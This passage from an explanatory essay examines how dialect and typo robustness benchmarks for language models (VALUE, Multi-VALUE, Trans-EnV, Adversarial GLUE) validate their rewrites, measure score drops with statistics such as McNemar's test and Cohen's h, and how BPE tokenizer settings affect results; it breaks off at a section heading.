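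GPT-4o-mini wrote the AAE text in AAVENUE but had no obvious advantage on it, with the largest or second-largest drop of the five models on four of the five tasks. However, it is a small model and might have done even worse on AAE written by another model. To separate the effect of authorship from differences in robustness, researchers could have two model families each rewrite the same test and then score both families on both versions. If each family's score drops less on its own version, authorship is affecting the results. If one family does better on both, it is probably just more robust.

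## Checking that the meaning and the answer survive

A rewritten item belongs in a benchmark if a speaker of the dialect could say it, if it means what the original meant, and if the original label is still correct. An item can meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| Rewrite | Could a speaker say it? | Same meaning? | Label still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a persistent problem which has not been solved" becomes "which done not been solved" (VALUE) | No | Yes | Probably |
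| People who "influenced your life" become people who "infected your life", in a pair of duplicate questions (Adversarial GLUE) | Yes, though it sounds odd | No | Yes |
| "She studies linguistics" becomes "She study linguistics", in a test of grammar (CoLA) | Yes, in AAE | Yes | Disputed |

At least four of the five people who checked the "infected" item still called the questions duplicates, presumably because they guessed which word the writer meant.

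Most checks on dialect text cover only whether a speaker could say the sentence. VALUE and Multi-VALUE asked annotators about grammar but did not ask them to answer the test item, so a sentence they accepted can still have a wrong label.

### How AAE speakers judged VALUE's rules

For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues worked with DataWorks, a Georgia Tech initiative that involves people from under-represented and economically disadvantaged groups in data work. The annotators were AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community, and four volunteers helped design the check. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 pairs of SAE originals and rewritten sentences, with the changed parts highlighted. They said whether the rewritten sentence made sense and marked any wrong changes.

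In early rounds the speakers often disagreed. The team discussed this with them and found that the speakers had much the same grammar but different intuitions about what is awkward to say in a given setting. The speakers therefore helped write a separate 10-point scale for how their community would receive a sentence, on which 1 was "not very cool", 5 "a bit sensitive", 7 "passing" and 10 "cool".

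One sentence shows why the distinction is useful. The rules turned "Sally, who had cut her off" into "Sally, done cut her off", which is grammatical and reports the same event. But an annotator explained that people would say it this way if they were getting mad while telling the story. The added anger could change the answer in a sentiment task, though not in an entailment task. The speakers' objection to the spelling "dey" concerned how people write AAE, which neither the grammar question nor the social scale was designed to measure.

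These are the results for the ten rules that the speakers judged:

| Rule | Edits judged | Accepted by at least two of three | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null genitive | 573 | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Uninflected verbs | 761 | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| Dropped auxiliaries | 638 | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| "Got" for "have" | 290 | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Negative concord | 584 | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| "Done" and "been" | 670 | 95.4% | 72.7% |
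| Future "gon" and "finna" | 197 | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Negative inversion | 101 | 95.0% | 69.3% |
| Dropped relative pronoun | 489 | 94.1% | 58.3% |
| Existential "it" or "dey" | 304 | 91.4% | 57.9% |

Majority vote counts an edit as correct even when one of the three speakers objects to it. The rules score very well on this measure, but for the dropped relative pronoun, 36% of the edits drew an objection from exactly one speaker.

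The team also reported Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The speakers' alpha was 0.26, which is low, but alpha tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose each speaker accepted 92% of the sentences. Two speakers would then disagree on 15% of sentences by chance, and an alpha of 0.26 would mean they disagreed on 11%. They would agree on most sentences because both usually said yes, but would be only a little better than chance at picking out the same bad ones.

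The true accuracy of the rules is probably between the two columns. A single objection may come from a speaker who noticed a real error or from one who doesn't use that feature. Some annotators were also not used to seeing AAE in newspaper prose and rejected sentences that may have been grammatical.

The speakers could have missed other errors because they could see the original, which makes an ambiguous rewrite easier to understand. For example, one MNLI item is about a person whose dogs are all purebreds. If the rules drop "are" from "none of mine are mutts", the result is "none of mine mutts", which can sound like an unfinished sentence about "my mutts". The tested model is not given the SAE version of that sentence.

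The speakers found the "ass" constructions sensitive because outsiders have long mistaken them for swearing, so the team also left them out of the check. The team kept the rule for them in the benchmark, where it changed 30% of MNLI items, more than any other grammatical rule. The check did not cover the dictionary either, so the high scores in the table do not apply to the two most common kinds of edit in MNLI.

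### Multi-VALUE's annotators

For Multi-VALUE, Ziems and colleagues recruited speakers of ten dialects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Applicants first took a quiz, usually about nine questions long, in which they judged sentences from linguistics journals. Each new sentence was chosen to rule out as many of the remaining dialects as possible. The team accepted people whose answers fitted the dialect they said they spoke.

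The quiz was a sensible way to exclude people who had misreported their dialect, but speakers whose usage differs from the linguistic literature were less likely to pass it. The rules that the remaining speakers judged come from the same literature, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

The 72 people who passed judged about 19,000 sentence pairs, with three judgements per pair. Of the 189 rules, 92 had at least five different example sentences. All 92 scored above 81% by majority vote, and 55 had no errors. With only five examples, however, a rule that is right 80% of the time would still get all five right about a third of the time.

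The annotators were spread very unevenly over the dialects. These are the figures for the five dialects that Wegmann and colleagues used in GLUE-dialect:

| Dialect | Annotators who speak it | Rules in Multi-VALUE | Rules checked by speakers of any dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| Indian English | 11 | 90 | 82 |
| Appalachian English | 4 | 65 | 51 |
| Urban AAE | 1 | 118 | 79 |
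| Colloquial Singapore English | 0 | 67 | 52 |

Multi-VALUE counts 52 of the Singapore English rules as validated, although no speaker of Singapore English took part. Speakers of other dialects that share those features must have judged them. Their judgments are reasonable evidence that a rule can produce a grammatical sentence in some dialect, but a feature may have different limits in Singapore. The published list of accuracies also omits the pervasive "give" passive ("John give his boss scold"). For urban AAE, the speakers' majority verdict was based on one person's opinion.

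People filling in the form judged whether a sentence looked "like something you could say", and a sentence can pass that test even if its meaning has changed. Some Indian English speakers use "he" for women, and one rule, with an accuracy of 97.4%, turns "Susan is a nurse but she does not like to put drips on patients" into "Susan is a nurse but he does not like to put drips on patients". In a story about Susan and her brother, the same rule could turn the question "Where does she work?" into "Where does he work?" Even a reader who knows the feature would probably name the brother's workplace, and that answer would be marked wrong.

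Another rule, with a perfect score, turns "one of the most radical students" into "one of the radical students". A speaker may still understand this as a superlative, but the form did not include a question about this.

Its design may also have encouraged people to approve sentences. They could move on at once if they accepted a sentence, but if they rejected it, they had to list the faulty parts and try to write a better version, with a bonus of one cent for a good one.

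### How small errors add up

If each edit is right with probability p and errors are independent, a sentence with k edits is entirely right with probability pᵏ:

| Accuracy of each edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 85% | 72% | 52% | 27% |

Eight edits at 95% accuracy therefore leave only 66% of sentences intact, although every rule involved would look reliable in a table of accuracies.

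The speakers in VALUE judged about 4,600 edits in 2,556 sentences, or 1.8 per sentence, so errors compounded only slightly. At the average majority accuracy of 96%, about 93% of the sentences would have no errors.

In Multi-VALUE, annotators judged whole rewritten questions from CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset. They found 82.7% of the Chicano English questions fully acceptable and 66.1% of the Indian English ones. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the higher density of dialect features in Indian English.

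The number of edits per question is probably only part of the reason. The 66.1% for Indian English happens to match eight edits that are each right 95% of the time, but questions in a conversation are short, and "What was it called?" hardly has room for that many. If a typical Indian English question had three edits, a total of 66.1% would mean each was right only 87% of the time, or 81% if it had two. Most of the rules scored above 95% when annotators judged them one by one, so either they do worse on these questions than on the other sentences in the check, or they interfere with each other, as in "What-all have been it called?"

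### Trans-EnV's meaning checker

Lee and colleagues had six language models each produce 25 rewrites for Trans-EnV, and three annotators judged whether each rewrite followed the guideline for its feature and kept the original meaning. Gemma-2-27B, the model that wrote the benchmark, followed the guideline in all 25 rewrites and kept the meaning in 23. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, also followed the guideline every time but kept the meaning in only 14.

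A sample of 25 is very small for a benchmark with 38 varieties and six datasets. With 23 successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 98%. The team chose annotators for their academic-level English and told them about the features, but did not require them to speak the dialects. The annotators could confirm that a rewrite followed its guideline, but a rewrite can do that and still be something no one would say, such as "fishs".

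The benchmark relies more heavily on its automatic checker, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers compared the checker's decisions with human judgements on 200 rewrites it had accepted and 200 it had rejected. Its recall was 97.0%, so it rarely rejected a good rewrite. Its precision was 83.6%, so about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning.

If one accepted edit in six changes the meaning and the errors are independent, an item with two edits, about the average, has a 30% chance of containing at least one such change. The real share may be lower, since some of the rewrites in the test may already have contained several edits. However, rejecting an edit only restores the previous version, so any damage the checker missed earlier stays in the text.

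Some of the misses probably come from the checker's instructions, which are to confirm that all keywords and numbers are still there and to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions. But prepositions can determine the answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose a shop reduced a price "to $20" and the program drops the preposition, as it does for several kinds of ESL English. "The shop reduced the price $20" has the same keywords and number, but most readers would subtract 20.

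Trans-EnV's documentation nevertheless states that the team verified that the data contain no errors, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 83.6%.

### Asking people for the answer

The most direct way to check a label is to have people answer the rewritten item. This is especially important when researchers attack models, because an attack that changes the correct answer shows nothing about the model. For Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues had five crowd workers label each altered item that passed the automatic filters. The researchers kept an item only if at least four workers gave it the original label.

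The paper states that around 90% of generated examples were invalid, either because the meaning had changed or because they misled people too, but its own breakdown does not support that. The 90% is roughly the share of items removed across all stages, and most were removed before anyone had read them. Depending on the task, 41% to 64% of the items with altered words were removed because they failed to mislead all three target models, which has no bearing on whether their labels were right. Another 16% to 39% were removed because too many words had been changed.

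The breakdown does show what share of the remaining items people rejected:

| Task | All word-level attacks | Typos (TextBugger) | Synonyms (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 53% | 22% | 63% |
| RTE | 58% | 26% | 57% |
| QQP | 68% | 45% | 71% |
| QNLI | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| MNLI | 71% | 35% | 78% |

So people rejected more than half of what they saw, which is still a serious problem for anyone who uses such attacks without human checks. Typos did much less harm than synonyms, probably because readers can usually recover a misspelled word but have no reason to suspect a correctly spelled one. That is encouraging for typo benchmarks, but the published GLUE-typo example has typos in a much larger share of its words than these items do.

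Some of the rejected items would have failed even without an attack. The same workers labelled 100 unaltered items per task, and their majority vote matched the official label on 95% of the SST-2 items but only 85% of the MNLI ones. Researchers therefore need people's answers on the originals as well to measure how much damage a rewrite does.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made that comparison for nine attacks that replace whole words. They showed 378 people reviews of films and businesses, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative. Each person read five attacked reviews and the original versions of five others, so nobody could compare two versions of the same review.

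People gave the correct label for 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the attacked ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that the attacks changed how people understood all of the 28.1% that were mislabeled, because people also mislabeled 11.2% of the originals. Accuracy ranged from 55.4% with the two worst attacks, barely better than guessing, to 87.5% with the best, almost as high as with the originals.

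These percentages don't apply to dialect rules, which mostly leave the content words unchanged, but the same design could easily be used to test them. Researchers could give Indian English speakers a mixture of original and rewritten questions, never both versions of the same one, and have them answer from the passage. If the speakers did worse on the rewritten questions, the difference would estimate how many labels the rules had invalidated. None of the checks on VALUE, Multi-VALUE or Trans-EnV did this.

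### How people make gold sets

A gold set replaces faulty rewrites with text from speakers. For VALUE, annotators looked at each rule-generated sentence and either confirmed that it was natural or translated the SAE original themselves:

| Task | Rule-generated and confirmed | Translated by speakers | Share translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,489 | 930 | 21% |
| QNLI | 2,690 | 633 | 19% |
| QQP | 2,932 | 2,696 | 48% |
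| RTE | 547 | 182 | 25% |
| SST-2 | 404 | 188 | 32% |
| STS-B | 1,608 | 474 | 23% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 225 | 204 | 48% |

The whole set has about 17,200 items. (VALUE lists a total of 792 for RTE, but the parts add up to 729, so two digits were probably swapped.) Speakers translated nearly half of the QQP items, perhaps because these items are questions and speakers had objected to two of the rules when applied to questions.

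About 69% of the gold set is still unedited rule output. Speakers confirmed it was natural, but someone who only has to approve a sentence will probably accept wording they would not have chosen themselves. The gold labels come from GLUE, since the speakers did not answer the items again.

The two CoQA gold sets began with the questions that Multi-VALUE's rules had changed, 1,726 in Chicano English and 6,825 in Indian English. Annotators could rephrase a faulty question or remove the faulty edits, which left 1,498 Chicano English and 5,289 Indian English questions in dialect. The team then added the questions that the rules had never changed. As a result, only about 19% of the Chicano English set is in dialect, compared with at least 66% of the Indian English set. A model could therefore handle Chicano English badly without losing many points on the Chicano English set.

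Neither project reports the total cost of its gold sets, but Adversarial GLUE reports what it paid to have labels checked. Wang and colleagues paid workers $1 per batch while they trained on the MNLI task and $2 per batch for the real work. With ten items in a batch and five workers per item, checking one item cost about $1. Workers rejected 71% of the MNLI items, so each item that survived cost about $3.40. Writing a translation takes longer than choosing a label, so a gold set in which speakers write every item would cost more.

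Finding speakers can be harder than paying them. A team building a gold set for Singapore English would have to recruit from outside Multi-VALUE's annotators, and a team building one for urban AAE would find only one speaker among them.

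## Measuring the drop

Once a benchmark has two versions of every item, researchers can summarize a model's results in three ways. Let s be the model's score on the original text and t its score on the transformed copy:

Absolute drop = s − t

Relative drop = (s − t) / s

Score on the copy = t

These can rank the same two models differently:

| Model | Original | Copy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
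|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 11.1% |
| B | 60 | 52 | 8 points | 13.3% |

B has the smaller absolute drop and A the smaller relative drop. A is the better choice for a dialect speaker because it gets far more of the copy right.

In Multi-VALUE, Ziems and colleagues tested two sizes of the model BART on turning questions into database queries. When the questions were in Singapore English, the smaller model's score fell from 49.3 to 41.9 and the larger model's from 67.9 to 60.3. The smaller model lost slightly fewer points (7.4 against 7.6) but a larger share of its score (15.0% against 11.2%).

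Relative drops also depend on which score researchers divide by. Multi-VALUE reports drops on database queries as percentages of the SAE score, but its percentages for conversational questions appear to be shares of the dialect score. On conversational questions, BERT fell from 77.2 in SAE to 61.5 in Singapore English, which is a drop of 20.3% relative to the SAE score, but the published figure is 25.4%. The absolute drop of 15.7 points doesn't depend on the choice of divisor and is easier to picture as about 16 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

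Some researchers compute the relative drop for each item and average the results. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two problems with this. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses. And if the model got the original wrong, the formula divides by zero, so researchers leave the item out. In one example, Llama 2 answered a question about derivatives incorrectly but got it right when the question was in capitals, a gain the average would miss.

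Ackerman and colleagues suggest Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 · arcsin(√t) − 2 · arcsin(√s)

Cohen's h is −1.57 for a fall from 80% to 10% and +1.57 for the reverse. It gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a drop from 99% to 94% counts about three times as much as one from 55% to 50%. That may be reasonable, since the model's error rate rises sixfold in the first case but only from 45% to 50% in the second. Few readers can picture an h of −0.1, though, so it works best next to the drop in percentage points.

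### Losses and gains

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right in the original and 880 in the copy. The drop is two points, but very different changes could lie behind it. Call an item a loss if the model's answer goes from right to wrong, and a gain if it goes from wrong to right:

| | Few flips | Many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 880 | 830 |
| Losses | 20 | 70 |
| Gains | 0 | 50 |
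| Wrong both times | 100 | 50 |
| Share of answers that flipped | 2% | 12% |
| McNemar's statistic | 20 | 3.3 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, estimates whether a difference like this could be chance. If rewriting made no difference overall, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Twenty losses in 20 flips would be astonishing, but 70 in 120 would not. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

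χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 400/20 = 20 with few flips and 400/120 = 3.3 with many. The usual threshold is 3.84, and chance alone gives a higher value about 5% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 18.1 and 3.0.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The adapted version counts only evidence that the model got worse, which makes it more sensitive. With it, 70 or more losses in 120 flips would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the same result would pass the 5% threshold. Testing in one direction is defensible if nobody expects an improvement. But rewriting sometimes raises scores, as it did for RoBERTa on RTE,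 so dialect researchers should probably test in both directions.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference, so a two-point drop would look like noise even when few answers flip. Comparing the answers item by item reduces the standard error to 0.4 points with few flips and 1.1 with many. Readers cannot run this better test if a paper publishes only average scores.

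Some answers flip even when the question has not been rewritten. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same questions with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers flipped because of tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. On different hardware or software, up to 2.8% flipped. In these runs, the model always produced its most likely next word. With a little randomness added, about 20% of its answers to one set of exam questions flipped from run to run. A high flip rate on dialect text is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers have also run the original text twice.

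More flips also mean that a test needs more items. If p is the share of answers that flip and d is the true drop, both as fractions, the number of items for an 80% chance of detecting the drop is roughly

N = 7.85 · p / d²

If 12% of items flip between correct and incorrect, detecting a two-point drop takes about 2,400 items and detecting a one-point drop takes about 9,400. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme case in which two models disagreed on 241 items but their total scores differed by only one. Confirming a difference that small would take about 2.4 million items.

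Testing many dialects or models also produces false positives. Wegmann and colleagues ran 26 McNemar tests and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each test statistic had to exceed about 9.6. But the tests compared tokenizers, so they do not show whether any model's drop on GLUE-dialect was significant.

McNemar's test works only if every answer is right or wrong. CoQA gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one, so for Multi-VALUE, Ziems and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. This works as follows:

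1. Draw items at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test.
2. Compute the model's score on the original and rewritten versions of those items, and take the difference.
3. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the drop disappears.

On the gold sets, RoBERTa's drop from 81.8 to 77.7 for Indian English was significant, but its drop to 81.6 for Chicano English was not.

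CoQA's questions come in conversations, and Ziems and colleagues found that one misunderstood question could lead to errors on later questions that the rules had not changed. These errors are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole conversations. Resampling single questions could make a drop look more certain than it is.

No significance test can identify the cause of a drop. Garbled questions and wrong labels also produce more losses than gains.

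### Items that stayed the same

Unchanged items dilute a drop. If a share u of the items stayed in SAE and the model's answers to them did not change, then

Drop on rewritten items = overall drop / (1 − u)

In the worst-affected task in GLUE-dialect, 18% of the items were never rewritten, so a two-point drop overall would mean a drop of about 2.4 points on the rewritten items.

Correcting for the share of questions changed matters much more for Chicano English, where the rules changed only 22% of the CoQA questions, than for Indian English, where they changed 85%. RoBERTa lost 0.3 points on the synthetic Chicano questions and 5.7 on the Indian ones, a 19-fold difference. Dividing each drop by the share of changed questions gives 1.4 and 6.7 points, less than a fivefold difference. The corrected figures are rough because the Chicano drop was too small to distinguish from chance and some errors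 spread to unchanged questions.

Dilution by unchanged items does not affect McNemar's statistic, provided the model answers them the same way both times, because they then add nothing to the losses or the gains. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money to run and add no evidence.

### Which features cause errors

To test VALUE's rules one at a time on the second sentences in MNLI, Ziems and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on SAE. For each rule T, they calculated

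r_T = correct answers that turned wrong / correct answers on items the rule changed

| Feature | Correct before the change | Turned wrong | r_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Negative concord | 625 | 43 | 6.9% |
| AAE vocabulary and spelling | 4,902 | 290 | 5.9% |
| Dropped relative pronoun | 324 | 19 | 5.9% |
| Dropped auxiliaries | 1,477 | 62 | 4.2% |
| "Done" and "been" | 457 | 14 | 3.1% |
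| Uninflected verbs | 1,526 | 44 | 2.9% |

Negative inversion ranks first because of a single error, on the sentence "Won't nothing be enough to explain his strong opinion". With one error in 11 items, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 38%.

The result for negative concord is more informative because Ziems and colleagues also recorded which wrong answer the model gave. It switched to "contradiction" in 29 of the 43 errors (67%), compared with about 38% of the errors for vocabulary. The model was probably treating the second negative word as a real negation, the mistake an SAE reader might make.

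But r_T counts only losses, since it leaves out every item that the model got wrong at first. The vocabulary changes alone turned about 290 correct answers wrong, or three points on a set of 9,682 items. Yet with all the rules applied, RoBERTa's MNLI score fell by only 0.8 points, from 83.6 to 82.8. Much of the difference probably comes from items that the model got wrong at first but right after the changes. Another possible reason is that the full copy rewrites both sentences, so their words still match.

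The measure also lacks a baseline for arbitrary edits. Almost any change to a sentence will flip some answers the model was unsure of, even if the new sentence is also in SAE. When Ackerman and colleagues paraphrased BoolQ questions with a program, Llama-3-70B's score fell from 89% to 85%, though some of the paraphrases may have been faulty. If rewording MNLI sentences within SAE turned 3% of correct answers wrong, the 2.9% for uninflected verbs would not be evidence of a special difficulty with dialect. Researchers could check this by making an SAE edit of similar size to each item and calculating the same ratio.

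### The worst of several rewrites

When an item has several rewrites, researchers can average the model's scores on them or keep only the lowest. Stanford's HELM, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced, uses the lowest:

Worst-case score = (1/N) · Σ min(score on each rewrite of the item)

HELM tests robustness with mild, natural changes to each question, such as capitalization and common misspellings. If a model answers a question correctly in capitals but not with a misspelling, it gets no credit for that question. HELM sums the scores over all N items. It does not search for each model's weak points, as an adversarial attack would. It applies a similar method to African American English (AAE) by substituting words.

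Unlike an average, the worst-case score shows whether a model's errors fall on the same items across rewrites. Suppose a model gets 90% right on each of three rewrites of a benchmark. Its worst-case score is 90% if it fails on the same items every time, but 73% if its failures are independent. With ten rewrites, independent failures would lower the score to 35%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between benchmarks with the same number and kind of rewrites.

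HELM also includes edits that should change the answer, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would otherwise appear robust. These edits come from existing hand-made sets for two of its tasks, BoolQ and IMDB film reviews.

### Two kinds of variation at once

The drop for ESL text with typos need not equal the sum of the separate drops. Liu and colleagues measure the difference with an interaction term, δ:

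δ = (Δ_ESL + Δ_Typo) − Δ_Comb

Each Δ is the absolute drop from the score on clean Standard American English when the input is ESL text, has typos, or both. δ compares the combined drop with the sum of the two separate drops. It is zero when they are equal, positive when the combined drop is smaller, and negative when it is larger.

For example, Llama-3-8B lost 20.6 points on MMLU with ESL text, 19.1 with severe typos and 26.9 with both, so δ is 20.6 + 19.1 − 26.9 = 12.8 points. A question the model already gets wrong because of the grammar cannot be lost again because of a typo, so this overlap does not mean that one kind of variation protects the model from the other.

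The model could also lose only 44.2 points before reaching chance, since it started at 69.2% on a four-option test where guessing gets 25%. It kept 53% of that margin on ESL text and 57% on text with typos. If the two effects multiplied, it would keep 30% of the margin and lose about 31 points, which would leave an unexplained difference of only about four points.

Any error in the clean score carries over into δ. Llama's clean score of 69.2% looks doubtful, because typos in 10% of the words lowered its score by 10.5 points in SAE but only about one point in ESL text. A second run on the clean questions would show whether 69.2% was too high.

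### What the model was trained on

The measured drop can depend heavily on the training data. A model trained on Standard American English (SAE) has to generalize to the dialect, while one trained on transformed text can learn the new forms from examples. On Singapore English questions from CoQA, RoBERTa scored 68.8 after training on SAE and 80.2 after training on synthetic Singapore English. It scored 81.8 on SAE, so the drop is 13.0 points with SAE training and 1.6 points with synthetic Singapore English training.

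In the VALUE paper, the "1.5% drop" on SST-2 is the gap between a model trained on SAE and one trained on both dialects, with both tested on the same AAE text. The SAE-trained model's score fell by more, 2.2 points, between SAE and AAE text.

Wegmann and colleagues list separate computing time for three versions of GLUE, which suggests that they trained their models on each version before testing them on it. If so, the scores on GLUE-typo and GLUE-dialect mainly measure how well a model can learn from such text. *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024) found that BERT adapts to new words and meanings more easily than to changes in spelling. Training on the transformed text may therefore reduce the drop from dialect more than the drop from typos.

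### What to publish with a drop

A paper can report a useful result in a few sentences, for example: "The model, trained only on SAE, answered 900 of 1,000 original items correctly and 880 of the rewritten ones, with 70 losses (right to wrong) and 50 gains (wrong to right). The rewriting rules changed 820 items. Running the originals twice flipped 13 answers, and rewording the items within SAE caused 45 losses and 43 gains."

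The drop was 2.4 points on the rewritten items and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Rewording within SAE flipped 88 answers between right and wrong, compared with 120 for the dialect, but its losses and gains nearly cancelled out. The reader would still need to know how many rewrites had changed the meaning or the correct answer. A benchmark that mixes dialects should report these figures for each dialect.

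Publishing the score for every item is better still, because others can then run whichever test they prefer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for all 19 of its models, so anyone can check its results without running the models again.

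## How splitting words into tokens affects the results

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. If "doing" is a single token, the model learns its vector from every "doing" in the training text. The spelling "doin" may be split into two tokens, "do" and "in", and the model then has to learn that these two common words together sometimes mean "doing". So part of a drop in score on dialect or misspelled text could come from the way the tokenizer splits it.

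### Byte-pair encoding

Most recent models use a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary from a large body of text:

1. Start with single bytes, which for English means letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

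To split new text, the tokenizer makes the same joins in the same order.

Suppose the text contains "doing" six times, "going" five times, "sing" three times and "doin" once. The letters "i" and "n" appear next to each other 15 times, more than any other pair, so the first new token is "in". The next three are "ing", "oing" and "doing". With this vocabulary, "doing" is one token, but "doin" is split into "d", "o" and "in". In real text, "do" is common enough to become a token too, so "doin" is split into "do" and "in", which is the example Wegmann and colleagues give.

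### Vocabulary size, source text and boundaries

Wegmann and colleagues built 12 BPE tokenizers to find out which settings matter. They started from one with 32,000 tokens and changed one setting at a time.

One study tested five vocabulary sizes, from 500 to 128,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary splits "jumper", the British word for a sweater, into "j", "um", "p" and "er". With 32,000 tokens, the word is split into "j" and "umper", and with 64,000 it is a single token. The common typo "teh" also becomes a single token at 64,000. Recent models have large vocabularies, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

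The team also varied the text from which BPE learns its vocabulary, using about 1.5 billion words each time. A vocabulary learned from Twitter has a single token for "lmao" but splits "precursor" into three. Vocabularies learned from Wikipedia or biomedical abstracts have a single token for "precursor" but split "lmao". The starting tokenizer used a mixture that included Reddit, books, news, reviews, emails and code.

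The third setting is the pre-tokenizer, a program that splits the text into word-like pieces before BPE begins. BPE cannot merge tokens across these splits.

| Pre-tokenizer | Where it cuts | "y'all" | "b4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | y'all (with the following space) | b + 4 |
| Spaces isolated | On both sides of a space | y'all | b4 |
| Spaces attached | Before a space, which stays with the next word | y'all | b + 4 |
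| Llama 3 | Also between letters and digits, and before most punctuation | y + 'all | b + 4 |
| GPT-2 | Also between letters, digits and punctuation | y + ' + all | b + 4 |

The GPT-2 and Llama 3 pre-tokenizers always split "b4" and "2day", so neither can be a single token, however often people write them. With spaces attached, "b4" could have become a token but was not frequent enough. Strict cutting also has the advantage of leaving room for more ordinary words. Of the five vocabularies in the table, only GPT-2's has a token for "queer".

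### One BERT model for each tokenizer

For each tokenizer, the team trained a BERT model from scratch on 750 million tokens of the mixed text. Each model has about 110 million parameters and took less than 15 hours to train on one graphics processor. The team then trained each model further on each task (fine-tuning) and scored it.

The team probably fine-tuned the models on typos before the typo test and on dialect before the dialect test, judging by the paper's computing budget. If so, the drops below are likely smaller than they would be for models that learned the tasks only in SAE.

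Changing the vocabulary size also changes the size of the model and how much text fits within the fine-tuning limit. BERT of this size stores 768 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up about 98 million parameters, more than the rest of the model. The model with a vocabulary of 500 is correspondingly smaller. Fine-tuning had a default limit of 128 tokens per item. A small vocabulary splits words into more tokens, so more long items would be cut off at the end.

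### Small vocabularies lose less to typos

These are the average scores on the four GLUE tasks:

| Vocabulary | Original | Dialect | Typos | Drop on dialect | Drop on typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 68.4 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 68.3 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 1.8 | 14.0 |

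Typos lower scores by twice as many points with the largest vocabulary as with the smallest. A large vocabulary has a single token for most common words, and a typo replaces that token with fragments that rarely appear in that combination in the training data. A small vocabulary already splits the correctly spelled word into short pieces, and the typo changes only some of them.

The drop on dialect is about two points at every size. That makes sense because Multi-VALUE mostly adds, removes and rearranges ordinary words. In "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", the tokenizer splits every word just as it would in a standard English sentence.

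The result might not hold for people who also spell their dialect differently. *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?* reports that when a model fine-tuned on one language is applied to a closely related variety with no standard spelling, the tokens no longer correspond to meaningful units, and the model does badly at tasks such as labelling parts of speech. GLUE-dialect contains little respelling, so it cannot be used to measure how much this matters for English.

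Which model is more robust depends on the text. On typos, the 500-token model has both the smaller drop and the higher score. On dialect, the two models' scores drop by nearly the same amount, but the 32,000-token model gets three more items right per hundred, so it serves dialect speakers better.

The 32,000-token model scores 3.2 points higher than the 500-token model on the original text and 3.2 points lower on typos. On a mixture of the two, the 500-token model would therefore score higher only if more than half of the messages were as garbled as GLUE-typo, and few services receive text like that.

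Wegmann and colleagues conclude that the pre-tokenizer matters more than the other two settings. This conclusion depends heavily on the tokenizer with no pre-tokenizer, which averaged 68.3 over the three versions of GLUE. The other four pre-tokenizers averaged between 75.7 and 76.6, a range of 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for vocabulary size. The choice among the usual pre-tokenizers therefore matters less than the overall conclusion suggests.

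### Larger vocabularies do better on form

The same models also learned the five tasks in which the answer depends on form:

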